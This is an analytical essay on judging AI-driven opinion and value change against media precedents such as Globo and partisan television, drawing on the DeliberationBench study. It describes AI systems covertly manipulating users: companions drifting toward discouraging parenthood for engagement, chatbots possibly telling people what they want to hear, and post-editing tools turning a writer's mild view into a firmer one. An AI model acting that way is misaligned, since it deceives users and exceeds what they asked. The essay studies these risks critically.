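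Users cannot count on the law to fill this gap. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the European Union's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and concluded that neither is likely to prevent a tool from biasing what people write. The rules mainly cover illegal, false or discriminatory content, and an edited post can be none of these. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to let approved researchers study systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as harm to elections or public debate. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a judge would count a slight change to a post as a systemic risk.

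## Reaching a verdict: three worked cases

Unlike television, chatbots reply to their users, adapt to them and edit what friends write to each other. Critics conclude that AI influence differs in kind from that of older media, while defenders of the parity argument answer that it differs only in degree. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "differs in kind" has at least three meanings, some of which weaken the parity argument more than others.

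### Three meanings of "differs in kind"

The phrase sometimes means that AI influences people through a mechanism no earlier medium had. It can also mean that a familiar kind of influence has passed a threshold, becoming strong, fast or widespread enough to have new consequences. Or it can mean that people have lost a safeguard that used to limit the influence or let them correct it.

Suppose a town has always let musicians play in its square. If one turns up with an instrument nobody has heard before, the town has no reason to change its rule, since residents never cared how the musicians made their sound. If another brings an amplifier so loud that people in nearby houses can't hold a conversation, the town does have a reason, because residents care about being able to talk at home. If a company fixes a loudspeaker to a lamp post and plays music from morning to night, the town may have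 a reason even if the volume is modest. Residents may have put up with the musicians partly because anyone could ask them to move on, and there is nobody at the loudspeaker to ask.

Premise 3 of the parity argument requires AI to resemble earlier media only in the respects that affect whether a value change is acceptable, so a new mechanism alone does not refute it. A critic who points out that chatbots personalize their replies still has to explain why personalization matters under the chosen test.

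A threshold defeats the argument if crossing it turns a good result into a bad one, or leaves people unable to respond. Someone who welcomes a fall from six children per family to three can consistently oppose a further fall to one, because a population cannot sustain that rate for long without immigration. But a critic who relies on a threshold has to say where it is and show that AI has crossed it. The experiments on chatbots do not show this, since most of the opinion change they measure fades within months.

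The loss of a safeguard weakens the argument from precedent most, because the safeguard may be part of what made the precedent acceptable. If people accepted television's influence partly because neighbours saw the same programmes and could argue about them, their verdict does not extend to AI conversations that nobody else sees. The critic must show that the verdict did depend on the safeguard and that nothing has replaced it. Someone who praises Globo only for its result can reply that shared viewing was never among her reasons. But even she has some reason to value it, since she would want people to be able to notice and correct a change that turned out badly.

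Rejecting the parity argument does not show that the AI-driven change is bad. The town may still decide that it likes the loudspeaker, but it has to decide that separately, because its reasons for tolerating musicians do not apply to a loudspeaker.

### A procedure and its main errors

A person who wants to judge a particular change can proceed as follows:

1. State the shift: whose values changed, from what to what, over how long, and what shows that AI caused it.
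2. Pick precedents by features that observers could have known before the outcome, and include both approved and condemned ones.
3. Name the test behind the verdict on each precedent, and apply the same test to the AI-driven change.
4. Compare the mechanisms, looking above all for safeguards that the precedent had and the AI system lacks.
5. Give the verdict, say how uncertain it is, and name a finding that would change it.

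The worst error is to set a shift measured in one survey session beside an effect that built up over years in a census. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. La Ferrara and colleagues found that Globo lowered births by 0.027 per woman, or about 1% of the 1970 average. A careless reader could conclude that nine minutes of AI does ten times as much as years of television. The two figures differ in almost everything that gives them meaning:

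| | Chatbot experiments | Globo in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers measured | Agreement with a policy statement | Live births |
| Whose average it is | People who had the conversation | All women aged 15 to 49 in areas with a signal, including those who never watched |
| When they measured it | Immediately afterwards | In censuses about ten years apart |
| What the makers wanted | To persuade | To entertain |

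A fairer comparison puts both effects in the same terms. Suppose that a conversation with a chatbot lowers the number of children people want by 0.3 when a researcher asks straight afterwards. In the contest between AI and skilled arguers, about 15% of the AI's effect remained five to ten months later. If the same share lasts here, the reduction shrinks to 0.045. If a fifth of adults have such a conversation, the average across the population falls by 0.009, a third of Globo's effect. The effect on births would probably be smaller, since some of these people will have as many children as they would have had anyway. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has measured this.

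Even a long, serious discussion can leave little trace in later surveys. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 US voters who had spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing policy at an event called America in One Room. Their views on immigration were scored from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with a control group, the changes in policy views seemed to disappear.

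A year after the weekend, though, the participants' voting intentions and actual voting still differed from the control group's, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. So it is also unsafe to infer from a faded survey shift that the experience changed nothing.

Another error is to credit AI with a change that was already under way, as may have happened when *16 and Pregnant* was credited with reducing teenage births. This mistake is especially easy to make with chatbots, because they arrived while many other things were changing.

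### An invented case: AI companions and family size

The country and all the figures in this case are invented. A company launches an AI companion in some regions four years before the rest. In the early regions, the average number of children that adults under 40 say they intend to have falls from 2.3 to 2.1 over those four years. A newspaper compares this with Globo's effect in Brazil and calls it progress.

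To estimate the companions' effect, we need to subtract any fall in the late regions from the fall of 0.2. If intended family size in the late regions fell from 2.3 to 2.2, only 0.1 is left to explain. If one adult in five uses a companion and users do not influence anyone else, the companions could account for that 0.1 only by lowering each user's intended family size by half a child on average. That is a very large effect for an app, and a reason to suspect another cause, such as rents rising faster in the cities where the company launched first. The effect on each user could be smaller if users do influence their friends.

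Intentions also differ from values. A woman may intend to have fewer children because she spends her evenings with an AI companion and has stopped looking for a partner, even though her idea of a good family hasn't changed. The survey would need to ask how many children people would ideally have, as well as how many they expect to have.

Suppose that the company chose its launch regions by lottery and that ideal family size fell by as much as intended family size. The companions then changed what people want, which raises the question of whether that change is acceptable. The approved precedent is Globo, and the condemned one is Berlusconi's network, Mediaset.

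The change has less in its favour than Globo's on the outcome test. Many people who call the fall in Brazilian births progress are thinking of women who had more children than they wanted. In the invented country, people already intended to have only 2.3 children on average. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, so the country will eventually shrink without immigration if people have slightly fewer children than they intend. Robin Hanson's worry about cultures that cannot sustain themselves therefore applies, but it is not decisive, because some of these people may have felt pushed towards parenthood and be better off without it.

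The endorsement test could give a result here, which it could not in Brazil. Researchers could ask people before the launch how they would feel about wanting fewer children as a result of using such an app, then ask the same people again after they had stopped using it for three months. Approval at both points would be much better evidence than approval from someone who still discusses the matter with the companion every evening. It would also take account of both the earlier and the later self, as Pettigrew proposes.

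Under the process test, Globo and the maker of an AI companion differ in their incentives. Globo had nothing to gain from smaller families, since large families watched novelas too. A companion's maker earns more when users spend their evenings with the app, and new parents have few free evenings. A system trained to keep people talking might drift towards replies that discourage parenthood, without anyone at the company intending it. A user who learned this about her companion might well stop trusting what it had told her about children, and in that case its influence was covert in Colburn's sense.

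By the control test, the invented country does better in one way than Brazil did under military rule, because its people noticed the change within four years and have a free press in which to argue about it. But they cannot examine the conversations that caused it, while Brazilians who disliked the families shown on Globo could point to an episode. The company can also change overnight how its companion talks about children, and the public can only ask for changes.

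The favourable verdict on Globo therefore does not apply here, because two safeguards are missing. Globo's owner had no stake in how large its viewers' families were, and everybody could watch and criticise its programmes. These facts do not show that the change is progress, and the way it came about is grounds for suspicion. Whether it is harmful remains open. The lack of visible harm after four years is little reassurance, since Mediaset's effects took longer to appear.

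Several findings could change this verdict:

- If late regions caught up with the fall before the companion reached them, the companion probably did not cause it, and there would be no AI-driven change to judge.
- If an independent sample of conversations showed that the companion belittled users' wish for a partner or children, the verdict should become a condemnation, even for someone who favours smaller families.
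- If the conversations were even-handed, and users kept their new ideals and approved of them after three months away, it would become much harder to object.

### Chatbots measured against deliberation

Before AI companions launch, a country can discuss what they may do. At the 2023 Meta Community Forum, a deliberative poll, Americans considered whether chatbots should offer friendly companionship but not romance. Researchers have since used such polls as a standard for judging AI influence, without relying on any precedent from the media.

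The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and means to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at America in One Room. A polling organisation recruited 526 registered voters as a representative national sample. They answered a questionnaire on 47 policy proposals, then received briefing papers setting out the best arguments for and against each one. Experts with opposing views had checked the papers.

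Over the weekend in Dallas, they discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Finally, they answered the same questionnaire in private. The organisers did not ask the groups to reach a decision, which reduced the pressure to go along with the majority. Another 844 voters answered the questions without attending.

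On 26 of the 47 proposals, large numbers of Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of these. Some movements were as large as 40 percentage points.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, argue that an AI system's influence on people's views should resemble the influence of a discussion in which participants hear opposing views and learn facts they lacked. Participants who change their minds in such a discussion do so mainly for reasons they accept. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind, and they can apply the standard without first deciding whether television was good for Brazil.

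This is still a parity argument, with deliberation in place of television. Change through deliberation is acceptable, AI's influence resembles it, and so AI's influence is acceptable too. Premise 2 is stronger in this version, since few people object to balanced information and civil discussion. But the argument depends just as much on premise 3, that AI's influence resembles deliberation.

To test the resemblance, the researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned US policy, such as taxes, fossil fuels and voting rules. The other half, from the Meta Community Forum, concerned chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 US adults online, asked each for their views on one topic and randomly assigned them to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three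 quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest discussed travel with it.

The supplement to *DeliberationBench* shows that the chatbots in the policy conversations were instructed only to keep the model's name and maker secret, not to persuade anyone. Participants were encouraged to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. This is closer to ordinary use than the experiments in which researchers told models to persuade people. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said afterwards that their views had changed.

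For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the US policy questions and for the questions about chatbots. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support, or lose less of it, after the conversations too, though not necessarily by the same amount. There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the correlation.

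Polarization, however, fell in the deliberative polls on US policy but not after the chatbot conversations. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With the chatbots it widened by 0.03 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The spread of opinion among all participants fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 with the chatbots. That rise was not significantly larger than in the control group, so it is safer to say that the chatbots failed to reduce polarization than that they increased it.

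Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than participants with opposing views would have, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that each person talked to the chatbot alone. A Republican at America in One Room spent a weekend with the same dozen people, some of them Democrats, and a chatbot that lists the arguments they might have made cannot replace them. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The chatbots influenced people in a similar direction to deliberation, but without the safeguard of meeting their opponents. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that AI will make people alike, since opinions did not converge.

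*DeliberationBench* is a procedural benchmark in its makers' terms, because a fair process sets the standard. But it measures the direction of the chatbot's effect, and two very different processes can have effects in the same direction. One of the proposals was to encourage new nuclear plants that minimise waste and safety risks. A chatbot might win support for it by describing reactor designs accurately or by inventing a safety report, and the average shift could be the same. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept this and recommend using the benchmark alongside checks on whether a model's claims are true and whether it represents other views fairly.

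They also name limits to the standard itself:

- No deliberative poll is free of bias, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing papers.
- The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share it. All the participants, in the polls and in the experiment, were in the United States.
- Polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed within a few years.
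- A chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll does, for instance by supplying a fact that the briefing papers lacked, and the benchmark would count this against it.

The comparison also assumes that people in another random sample would have changed their minds in much the same way. For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning and a high one as somewhat reassuring.

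The benchmark provides little evidence about value change, because most of its questions are about policies and the researchers measured views minutes after a conversation. The comparison is at least fair on timing, because the deliberative polls also measured views immediately, and those views later reverted as well. A reasonable verdict is moderately favourable but narrow: when people discussed policy with these six models in their default form, their views moved in directions that a respectable process also produces.

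The six models influenced people in very similar ways, although participants rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and GPT-5's much lower. How much a user likes a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how it is influencing her. If all the models share a slant, consulting a second one for a different opinion gives her little protection.

An unfavourable finding would matter most on the topics about chatbots. Participants considered, for example, whether chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service without telling users. If the models moved people towards permissive answers while deliberation moved them the other way, the companies' interests would be an obvious possible explanation. Hewitt and colleagues consider differences that benefit a model's maker especially worrying. The verdict would also worsen if transcripts showed that false claims had caused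 much of the change, or if repeating the poll with a new sample produced different shifts. It would improve if having several people talk with a chatbot together reduced polarization as the polls did.

### A post-editing tool beside partisan television

Partisan television is a precedent for influence with a political lean. According to *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), about a quarter of Republican primary voters watch more than eight hours a month of the US cable channel Fox News. About one in seven Americans watch that much partisan television of any kind. Relatively few committed viewers also watch channels from the other side.

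In a field experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The study had 763 participants, who typically watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week (Fortune, 2022). In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the researchers report that switching channels taught viewers new information and moderated their attitudes. They attribute much of a partisan channel's influence to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports mainly the stories that help its own side.

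Viewers of partisan television can find out what their channel leaves out by watching another one, and their views change when they do. Most know which side their channel is on, but few switch without being paid. Many Americans object to partisan television even with this safeguard. Defending an AI system by comparing it to Fox News or its rivals therefore shows at most that the system is no worse than something controversial.

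Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tools that rewrite users' posts and found that they tend to tilt posts on contested topics, even when told to keep the writer's meaning. Suppose a woman drafts a post that says she can see why some people want stricter gun laws. The tool returns a livelier version that says it is time for stricter gun laws, and she accepts it because it reads better. Her brother sees a firm opinion under her name and has no reason to suspect that she wrote anything else. He also can't switch to another channel, as a television viewer could.

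Newspaper editors who shorten and tidy readers' letters are an older precedent, and people generally accept the practice. An editor can also slant a letter, but the writer can see the printed version and complain, and other papers have other editors. But a single AI tool may edit posts for millions of people, and rival models tend to slant text in similar ways.

Using such a tool may also change the writer's own opinions, which Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test. In Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while a deliberately slanted AI system suggested how to continue. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved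 towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey, and most of them did not notice the slant. They were composing a text, not accepting a finished edit, and they took the survey straight after the task. If editing has a similar effect, though, Tsirtsis and colleagues' opinion model leaves out part of the influence, because it assumes that a tool changes only what others read.

By the outcome test, the verdict on such a tool depends on whether one agrees with its slant. A supporter of gun control who is tempted to welcome it should ask whether she would accept the same tool with the opposite slant, which would be easy to make. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added conservative viewpoints to the models' instructions, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed. In their simulations, opinion shifted most when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured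 the smaller side, so a tool like this could turn a minority view into the majority one.

The tool fails the process test regardless of precedent, because the woman asked for better wording and got a different opinion. It also does badly on the control test, since people can hardly contest a change that looks like their friends' sincere views. Partisan television may well have had a larger effect on its viewers, but they could find out what it was doing. The parity argument therefore fails here because the tool lacks that safeguard, even if its effect is small. The verdict is unfavourable and fairly firm about the design, but much less certain about the harm, because nobody has measured such a tool's effect on public opinion.

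A platform could easily fix this design fault by keeping each writer's draft and letting readers see it beside the edited post. Her brother could then check what she had written, much as a viewer can change channels. The verdict would be considerably better if people used the feature.

Evidence about users could also move the verdict in either direction. If a large study on a real platform found that writers usually reject edits that overstate their views, the tool would be little more than a nuisance. If it found lasting shifts in opinion, the case against the tool would be stronger, and its legal position in Europe might change too. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on systems intended to influence how people vote. A tool meant to polish posts isn't covered by those duties, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think the Act could apply if researchers showed that design choices in such tools affect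 opinions or votes.
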